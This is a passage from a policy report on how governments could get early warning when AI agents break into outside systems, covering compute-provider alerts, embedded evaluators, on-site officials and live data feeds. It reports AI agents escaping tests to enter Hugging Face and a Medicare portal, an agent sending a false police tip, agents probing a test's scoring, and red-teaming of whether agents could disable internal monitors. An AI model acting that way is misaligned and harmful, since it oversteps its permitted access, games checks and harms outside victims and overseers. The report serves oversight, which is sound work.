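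A similar problem arises when a developer rents chips from a company that has invested in it. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such close ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

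A provider has its own reasons to stop an attack. If its addresses keep sending malicious traffic, other networks may block them, which would harm all its customers. But it can disconnect the attacking machine and call the developer without telling anyone else. Penalties for failing to report would give it a reason to tell the authority too, and a victim's complaint would leave evidence that the provider knew about the attack.

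Strict rules might also drive customers abroad or encourage them to split a training run across several providers, as bank customers used to split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Providers could compare customer lists to catch splitting, but competitors that share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest government guidance on what providers may share, and a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both lists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that providers' records also leave out chips that companies keep on their own premises.

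The United States has considerable influence over data centres abroad because it can restrict the supply of chips. The November rule already uses this influence worldwide. Heim and colleagues would go further and give countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt similar oversight. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chipmakers and depends on the United States keeping its lead in the technology. Governments that do not share American worries about AI might offer lighter rules to attract business.

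These methods of evasion matter more for training runs than for incident alerts. A frontier developer is unlikely to move thousands of chips to another country just to avoid a rule about attacks it doesn't intend to make. But a rogue agent may need only a few machines, which it can rent or hijack anywhere. If it runs on a model that anyone can download, the large American providers may never see it.

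### How useful provider alerts would be

If automated tools flagged an attack and a provider confirmed it within a day, an official could know about it on day 1 or 2, compared with day 92 in the Medicare case. That would need staff on duty at both the provider and the authority. If the provider learned of the attack only from a complaint, it could not alert the authority until the victim noticed the attack, which might never happen.

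Providers' notifications are a reliable way to learn of large training runs, but not of incidents. Providers would miss quiet intrusions and misuse of public forms, and they would report many attacks by human criminals. Governments could rarely tell from an alert whether an AI agent was responsible. Feeds from developers' own systems would contain much more of the evidence needed to determine this. Providers are more independent of the developer than its own staff are, but less so than a victim with no stake in the company.

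Political support is strongest for rules that cover foreign customers. Microsoft wants mandatory screening, the Cloud Security Act has sponsors from both parties, and the executive branch has already imposed controls on Chinese customers. Reports on American developers would be harder to obtain, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 draft apply to dealings with foreigners. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* also questions whether monitoring cloud customers on a large scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with privacy-protecting technology. A duty to report confirmed attacks would avoid most of that monitoring.

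Governments could get some of the benefit without a new reporting law. American authorities can already order a provider to preserve its records for 90 days, and extend the order once, while they seek permission to read them. When a victim reports an attack, an official could send that order the same day to the company that controls the address the attack came from. Even if the provider had not recognised the incident, its records could show who was renting the machine.

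## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

A compute provider may detect an attack from a rented machine, but it cannot see what the agent on that machine was asked to do. An evaluator working inside the developer can read the agent's instructions and logs and ask the engineers to explain them. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let small teams of outsiders do this work. The evaluators found weaknesses that the companies had missed, and one team corrected a company's public account of its own risks. But the companies invited them to assess safeguards, not to warn of incidents, and received the findings first.

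*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for an arrangement in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model over the internet shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether the company's monitors work or how its staff respond to an alert.

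### METR's first visits

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out the first embedded assessment. In March 2026 one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions, according to METR (2026). Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses and concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but could miss any given attack.

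Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after Rein found it. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of Rein's colleagues at METR received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix the weaknesses.

METR and Redwood Research then did two pieces of work at OpenAI, one of which was the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The investigators planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They found that the agents had acted partly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

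The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

The other project tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks examining how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They could see the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities and wrote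 a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

This exercise began on 21 July, ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and examined the monitoring in place up to that day. It ended on 11 August, and METR announced it 72 days later, on 22 October. By then OpenAI had told METR that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

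### A second opinion on Anthropic's progress

METR's next assessment was much larger. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, models could become dangerous sooner than regulators expect.

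METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its main evidence was that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines scores from many tests. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

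In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", so the public report had understated the acceleration.

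METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Incident laws leave similar judgements to developers. A company whose estimate falls close to a threshold can choose the side that suits it without writing anything false. An outsider who sees only the published sentence has no way to object, but METR could because it had the private report. It published its conclusions a week after finishing its work, though 113 days after the date of the models in question.

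Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what the evaluators called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. An official could use those disclosures to identify which documents to request, but would still need the legal power to get them.

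### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies models that covertly work against their developers | Whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it occurs in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems and what they flagged, and some researchers to talk to |
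| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise while a model is training | Access to the models' internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably the monitoring system again | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

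Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and the two sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a government should not rely on it for independent warnings. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace but does not otherwise pay it.

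### What the chief executives promised

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

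OpenAI's signed terms with Transluce offer less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Sydney Von Arx, whose group found the agents' messages on public wikis, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Few engineers worried about an incident would use that route, especially after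 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The companies also keep some control over publication:

- Amodei proposed that Anthropic could redact information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The agreement for METR's autumn assessment was broader and let Anthropic redact anything not already public.
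- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that.
- Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

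The restriction on internal models is serious because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on one. If Transluce had seen that model break into a website during testing, Transluce could have told the board committee but not the public.

### Reasons for secrecy

The companies have some good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. An evaluator in the office may learn things that would help a rival build a better model, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. Publishing weaknesses in a company's monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned agent. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in Anthropic's monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

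Inviting evaluators also creates legal risk for a company, because someone could use their findings as evidence against it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. While embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators.

Other industries have ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Evaluators can work only on company devices, leave their notes on site and wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator under strict rules might carry fewer secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly.

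Most of these arguments concern publication or broad access, so they apply less to a short confidential notice to an authority. To warn of a break-in, an evaluator needs to tell an official which outside system an agent has entered, when, how, and whether the agent is still active. None of that would help a rival train a better model. The legal risk remains, because the notice might start a criminal investigation, but that is a weak reason for leaving the victim uninformed.

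### Four escalation routes

Charnock and colleagues set out four ways an agreement could deal with a serious finding.

| Where the finding goes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with no formal escalation | Companies accept it easily | Nobody senior has to see the finding or act on it |
| A senior employee responsible for safety | One named person must oversee the response | That person may play down the problem or lack the power to fix it |
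| The board or another independent oversight body | It can overrule management | It may lack independence, and somebody has to define what is serious enough |
| A government body | It may be able to investigate and order changes | Companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them |

Evaluators can alert the state directly only if they have a route to a government body. Under the other options, the finding stays inside the company, and an authority would hear of it only if the company chose to report it, which is self-reporting again, or if the evaluator published it. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least every three months, so an evaluator who noticed a break-in the day after publishing one report might not mention it publicly until the next.

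The route also needs triggers that both sides have agreed on in advance. Without them, an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement would have to decide alone whether a finding was serious enough to justify calling an official, knowing that a wrong guess could end the project. A trigger such as "an agent has entered an outside organisation's system without permission" leaves the evaluator much less to decide. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to specify the threshold for reporting, who receives the report and any information the evaluator must still withhold. They don't set the threshold themselves, but they suggest potential legal violations and imminent threats to safety as examples.

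Under the paper's proposal, an evaluator would first tell the senior employee, then take serious or unresolved problems to the board, and go to a government only if those steps failed. This order gives the developer a chance to correct the problem. It also reflects the evaluators' weak bargaining position, since a company that dislikes the terms can decline to invite them. The paper recommends starting with escalation only as far as the board, and treats escalation to a government as a later priority.

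That order works for a flaw in a monitoring system, which the company is best placed to fix and which may not have harmed anyone. It is too slow when an agent is already inside another organisation's servers, because waiting for the board to fail to act could take weeks, and an evaluator on a short visit may have left by then. A better agreement would have evaluators report a break-in to the company and the authority at the same time, and keep the slower sequence for weaknesses.

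Financial auditing offers a model for setting deadlines when evaluators report to the company before the government. If a US public company's auditor finds a serious illegal act that management will not correct, it must report to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice, it must send the commission its own report by the end of the next business day.

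Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators protected as whistleblowers from retaliation by their own employer as well as by the developer. An evaluation organisation that hopes the developer will invite it back has some reason to discourage its staff from contacting a regulator.

### What evaluators might have noticed in 2026

Before the Hugging Face breach, different OpenAI employees each saw some of the warning signs. An evaluator who read all the incident reports and had no test to finish might have connected them. Staff found a server intrusion on 5 July. If the evaluator had reported it to an authority within a day, the authority would have known at least five days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

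The November agreements would probably not have produced that warning. None of the assessors can read Slack, where they might have seen employees discussing the separate alerts. METR's first assignment covers a training run, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Apollo's assignment comes closer to covering the attack because it includes covert misbehaviour during internal use.

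Evaluators would have had little chance of spotting the Medicare breach among billions of runs when it happened. But an evaluator who had access to the report that OpenAI's security team had written by 12 August, and was required to pass it on within a day, would have told the Australian government by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI did.

Having evaluators on site is not enough to alert a government to incidents. Rein and Kaufman finished their work at OpenAI on 11 August, just before or just after its security team documented the Medicare breach. METR's team had been at Anthropic for almost seven weeks when the company found, on 28 September, that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither team had the job of looking for incidents. A government that wants evaluators to alert it to incidents has to ask for this explicitly and make sure that they can see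 the incident log.

### Well informed, but dependent on the host

A team that works inside the company continuously and can contact an authority directly could warn that authority within a day or two of the company's staff noticing an incident. It would rarely warn sooner, because it would mostly learn of incidents from the company's own monitors and employees. It could improve detection indirectly by finding gaps in the monitoring, as METR did at both companies. Short visits and quarterly reports are much too slow to serve as alerts.

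Evaluators would raise few false alarms because they can ask an engineer whether an attack was part of an authorised test, which a victim or a compute provider cannot easily do. They would still miss many incidents, because their teams are small and look only where their agreements allow. Few organisations have the skills for this work, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a type of incident that METR tends to overlook could be missed at two of the leading developers.

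These evaluators are only partly independent. METR and Transluce take no fees from the companies they assess, so they have less to lose than a commercial testing firm. But the host company decides whom to admit, what they see and whether to invite them back. People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. Charnock et al. suggest rotating the evaluators or having their colleagues outside the company review the findings.

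Voluntary assessments are politically easy. The companies have already started them, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Getting companies to agree to let evaluators report directly to a government is much harder. Illinois's new law, which requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, could be a starting point. A legislature could require such auditors, and any embedded evaluators, to notify an authority of a break-in, and could void any contract term that forbids it. Applying this duty to all companies would also remove the disadvantage that willing companies now face.

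If a company refuses to give an evaluator a document, the evaluator can only complain. A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily could also ask them to leave. It would be harder for a company to refuse an official with statutory powers.

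## Government officials stationed on site

No government is known to have stationed an official at a frontier developer. The closest precedent is nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every operating plant. These inspectors have legal rights that no evaluator at an AI company has. Even so, inspectors at one Ohio plant saw signs of severe corrosion without recognising them, and the damage went undiscovered until 2002.

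Unlike a contracted evaluator, a government liaison (an official who works at a company and reports to a public authority) could have a legal right to see the incident log and a duty to report any break-in. The liaison would also know whom to call at night.

A liaison could also bring in information from outside the company. If the police had passed Hugging Face's report to liaisons at each large developer, OpenAI's liaison could have asked the security team about it up to four days before the company recognised the agents as its own.

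A liaison works for only one government, but an AI agent may break into systems in any country. An American official stationed at OpenAI who read the write-up of the Medicare breach would still have had to find the right person in Australia. Without a contact at the Australian Signals Directorate, the official might have written to the same public inbox.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

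The NRC gets its power to inspect nuclear plants from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its predecessor began trialling on-site inspectors in 1974, and 20 were in place by 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 sped up the programme, which covered every operating site by 1981. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 of these "resident inspectors", including some at fuel plants and construction sites.

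Resident inspectors start the day in the control room, where the operators explain the state of the plant, and then attend the managers' daily planning meeting. They may spend the rest of the day reading the operators' logbooks, watching a test or repair, and asking employees whether they have safety concerns. They also check the plant's records of its problems and fixes, which are the closest equivalent to an AI developer's incident log. When something goes wrong, they make the NRC's first assessment on site. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* says the agency publishes the inspectors' assessments every quarter.

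The main rules are in the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) and its regulation on access, *Inspections* (2014). FindLaw shows the same access rights still in force in January 2025.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Number of inspectors | Two at a site with one or two reactors, three at a site with three |
| Office | Rent-free and private, with about 250 square feet suggested for a single-reactor site |
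| Access | "Immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, after identity and safety checks |
| Surprise | Plant staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to |
| Weekday cover | At least one inspector on site, with no gap longer than three working days |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | At least 50 hours of inspection a year per site, at unpredictable times |
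| Length of posting | Ten years at most |

A nuclear plant has to provide a soundproof office where an inspector can talk to any worker, but Apollo Research's evaluators have no such freedom at OpenAI.

Fifty hours covers less than 1% of the nights and weekends in a year, and a permitted gap in coverage that spans a weekend can last five days, twice as long as OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face. In that incident, the security alert of 27 June, the server failure of 4–5 July, the entry into Hugging Face on 11 July and the alert of 19 July all fell on weekends. A liaison who kept an inspector's hours would probably have been off site for all four.

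Nuclear plants must report emergencies to the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, so the NRC does not rely on its resident inspectors for the first alert. Telling an inspector on site does not satisfy this duty. An AI law could similarly require developers to report incidents themselves and use the liaison to check that they do.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Next to it they found a hole the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still kept the coolant in. The lining wasn't designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

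The NRC's resident inspectors knew of some of the evidence, including acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office. Plant staff had shown one inspector a picture of rust and acid on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. The inspectors did not know that these signs could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted on the signs only if it had considered them a significant safety concern.

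The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It happened because the NRC, the plant and the industry failed to learn from earlier leaks, the plant did not give safety problems enough attention, and the NRC failed to combine what it knew, according to the report. For example, some NRC staff knew that tests had shown leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but most did not. At that rate, the acid could have gone through the lid in about 20 months.

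Headquarters also had a chance to act sooner. After another plant found dangerous cracks in early 2001, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance written for such a decision and that it underestimated the risk. The NRC's estimate was already above the level the agency normally accepted.

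The inspectors' mistake resembles OpenAI's failure to connect the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. A liaison who read about the server intrusion in early July might also have filed it as a routine software flaw. Liaisons could reduce that risk by sending raw incident records to specialists who see records from every developer, instead of forwarding only what they find alarming.

GAO also found that the NRC had rated the plant's owner a good performer, which led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. The NRC is now reducing inspections across the industry. In March 2026 it adopted changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC argues that plants have become safer and that many inspections found very little. It is keeping two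 resident inspectors at each plant.

### Slow escalation at Silicon Valley Bank

Charnock and colleagues point out that US law also provides for on-site inspection of banks. Examiners can read a bank's internal records and question its managers, and at the largest banks some work on the premises all year. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had a dedicated team of Federal Reserve examiners but still failed in March 2023.

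The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Its examiners had issued six findings in late 2021 about how the bank would cope if depositors withdrew their money, and in 2022 they had criticised its board and risk management. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The examiners were slower to make the bank act. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required it to improve its risk management. The bank failed before they delivered it, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter bank rules, so he had some reason to stress the effects of a lighter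 approach, but the dates alone show that the process was slow.

At Davis-Besse, officials on site saw the evidence but missed its meaning. At Silicon Valley Bank, officials understood many of the weaknesses but took too long to force a response. A law that put officials inside AI companies would not by itself prevent either failure. The law would also have to give the officials training and a deadline, such as a duty to alert emergency staff within an hour of learning that an agent had entered an outside system. They should not need to build a case against the company before sending that alert.

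### What governments have arranged with AI companies

The US and UK governments have agreements to test companies' models, but these do not put officials inside the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new US government institute access to major models before and after their release. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar agreements and also tests companies' safeguards.

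This access can help get flaws fixed quickly. In 2025 the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But as the institutes and companies have described the agreements, they cover models and safeguards, not the internal records in which OpenAI documented the Medicare breach.

A newer American arrangement is mostly secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models by its deadline of 1 August 2026, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). After the White House met with technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported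 one detail, that the plan would exempt those models. Some members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework could place officials on site, but nobody has reported that it does. A review before release would not have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI never planned to release the model.

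Australia's review recommended staff placements with AI companies, which come closest to a liaison scheme. An official on such a placement would learn how a developer works, but would have no right to see its incident log unless the company agreed.

### Finding staff and keeping them independent

Even the NRC struggles to fill its posts. It offers residents a special pay scale and extra payments for moving and for staying. Until recently, they could spend only seven years at one plant. The commission raised the limit to ten because of "continued difficulty" in finding staff, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum by its secretary (Safford, 2025). The commission also opened the job to more applicants from the physical sciences.

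Governments would find it harder to recruit people who understand frontier AI, because developers can pay them far more. The US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Keeping one official on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, so covering five developers would take 25. If each cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $7.5 million, three quarters of the centre's budget. Having two officials at each developer on weekdays would cost $3 million, and an on-call rota could cover some of the remaining hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges plants for its inspectors' time, and an AI law could require developers to pay for officials' time in the same way.

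The longer officials stay, the greater the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to share the interests of the company it oversees. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. A resident who leaves a plant normally cannot be posted there again, though the agency can make an exception after at least four years of other assignments. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires inspectors at certain fuel plants to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

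An official stationed at an AI company might be hoping for a job there, so a ban on joining the company for a year or two after the posting would help, though it would also put off some good applicants. Shorter postings than the NRC's make sense because a developer's systems change much faster than a reactor does, and officials who moved between developers could compare how each one handles similar incidents.

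### Secrecy on both sides

Companies would worry about what a government might do with their secrets. Under US freedom of information law, anyone can request documents that a plant gives an NRC inspector, and the NRC may publish them. The law exempts trade secrets, but an AI developer might not trust officials to apply the exemption generously. Liaisons could limit the problem by reading sensitive material on site and sending out only the facts that responders need.

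A government may also want to keep an incident quiet. Officials might delay a public warning to protect an intelligence operation that uses the same model, or to avoid embarrassing a company that supplies the armed forces. The secrecy around the White House framework makes this concern harder to dismiss. Regularly publishing the number of alerts liaisons send and how quickly the authority responds would let legislators ask questions without exposing the companies' technology.

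### Who receives the liaison's report

An official is only as independent as the agency that receives the reports. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, would be an obvious recipient in the United States. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

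On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why.

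Critics told the news agency that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither report describes the White House changing a finding. But an informal line of command is a poor basis for an alert system, because nobody outside can tell who decided to act on or ignore a warning.

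A liaison who reported to the National Cyber Director in the White House could avoid most of the intake delay seen in the Medicare case, but might hesitate to send bad news about a company the president had just praised. A law could reduce this risk by requiring liaisons to send every alert to a cybersecurity agency and an independent inspector general at the same time, so that no single office could suppress it.

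### Fast after detection, but hard to enact

A well-placed liaison could tell an authority about an incident within hours of the company's staff noticing it, or on Monday morning if nobody was on call over a weekend. That would nearly eliminate the notification delay, and a direct line to emergency staff would shorten the intake delay. The detection delay would mostly remain. In the Medicare case, a liaison who read the log daily would have cut the total delay from 92 days to about 56, of which 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach.

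Like embedded evaluators, liaisons would raise few false alarms but miss whatever the company's monitors missed. Davis-Besse suggests that they would also sometimes overlook evidence they could see. Because the company could not withdraw their access or choose their replacements, they would depend on it less than an invited evaluator does, but they would depend more on the government in power.

The political obstacles are considerable. The NRC's inspectors can insist on access because a nuclear plant needs a licence and the agency can shut it down. Frontier developers need no licence to train or test a model, so a legislature would have to create a right of entry and a penalty for refusing it. Developers have offered to host private evaluators, and *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) suggests that this might deter legislators from intervening.

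The government could also use federal contracts to place officials at AI companies. The US Defense Department already stations staff at its suppliers' factories to check their work, and it could ask the same of AI companies that want its business. A contract could require access to the incident log and a call to a duty officer after any break-in. These terms would bind only companies that sell to the government, and a later administration could drop them without Congress's approval.

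## Live data feeds under monitoring agreements

Under a monitoring agreement, an authority or someone acting for it receives data from the company's systems continuously. It could therefore learn of an escaped AI agent as soon as the company does, even at 3am on a Sunday, whereas a government liaison can read the company's incident log only while on duty. How early a warning comes depends on what triggers the feed and how much the company's monitors catch. US nuclear plants, for example, have had a data link to their regulator since the early 1990s, but the operator switches it on only after declaring an emergency.

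### What a feed could carry

The simplest feed would carry counts, such as how many alerts the developer's monitors raised that day and how many runs its staff stopped. Counts reveal little about the technology, and a sudden jump might prompt an official to call the company. But counts don't identify victims. To warn a victim, an official needs to know which outside system an agent reached, when, and whether the connection is still open. Reports of emergency shutdowns are also worth sending automatically, because a company rarely halts an expensive run without good reason.

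| Type of data | Example | Suitable reader | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Every command an agent runs and every outside system it contacts | The authority's own software, with analysts to check what it finds | Which systems keep records |
| Automatic alerts | A message that an agent in a closed test has reached the internet | A duty officer | How the monitors work and what triggers them |
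| Company summaries | A monthly list of confirmed incidents | Policy staff | Which incidents to include and how to describe them |

If a feed carried only company summaries, the developer would again decide what counts as an incident. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group decides when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Researchers can learn a lot from such reports, but outsiders cannot tell how many other cases the company considered and dropped.

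Raw records avoid that selection, but there are too many for any government AI office to copy and search every day. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered about 50 petabytes. The developer could instead keep the records in a tamper-resistant log, as new US federal guidance recommends, and send the authority only what it needs to check them later.

In one common design, the logging software computes a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code, so altering an old entry would change every code after it. If the developer sent its latest code to the authority every minute, the authority could later check whether the records it obtained were the originals, without having stored their contents. The codes would not show whether the developer had logged everything.

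### The nuclear plants' data link

During the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC got its reactor data over a voice line. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Data System*, this was too slow and caused too many errors. Experts spent time checking doubtful figures and chasing problems that did not exist. At worst, wrong figures could have led the NRC to give local officials bad advice about protecting the public.

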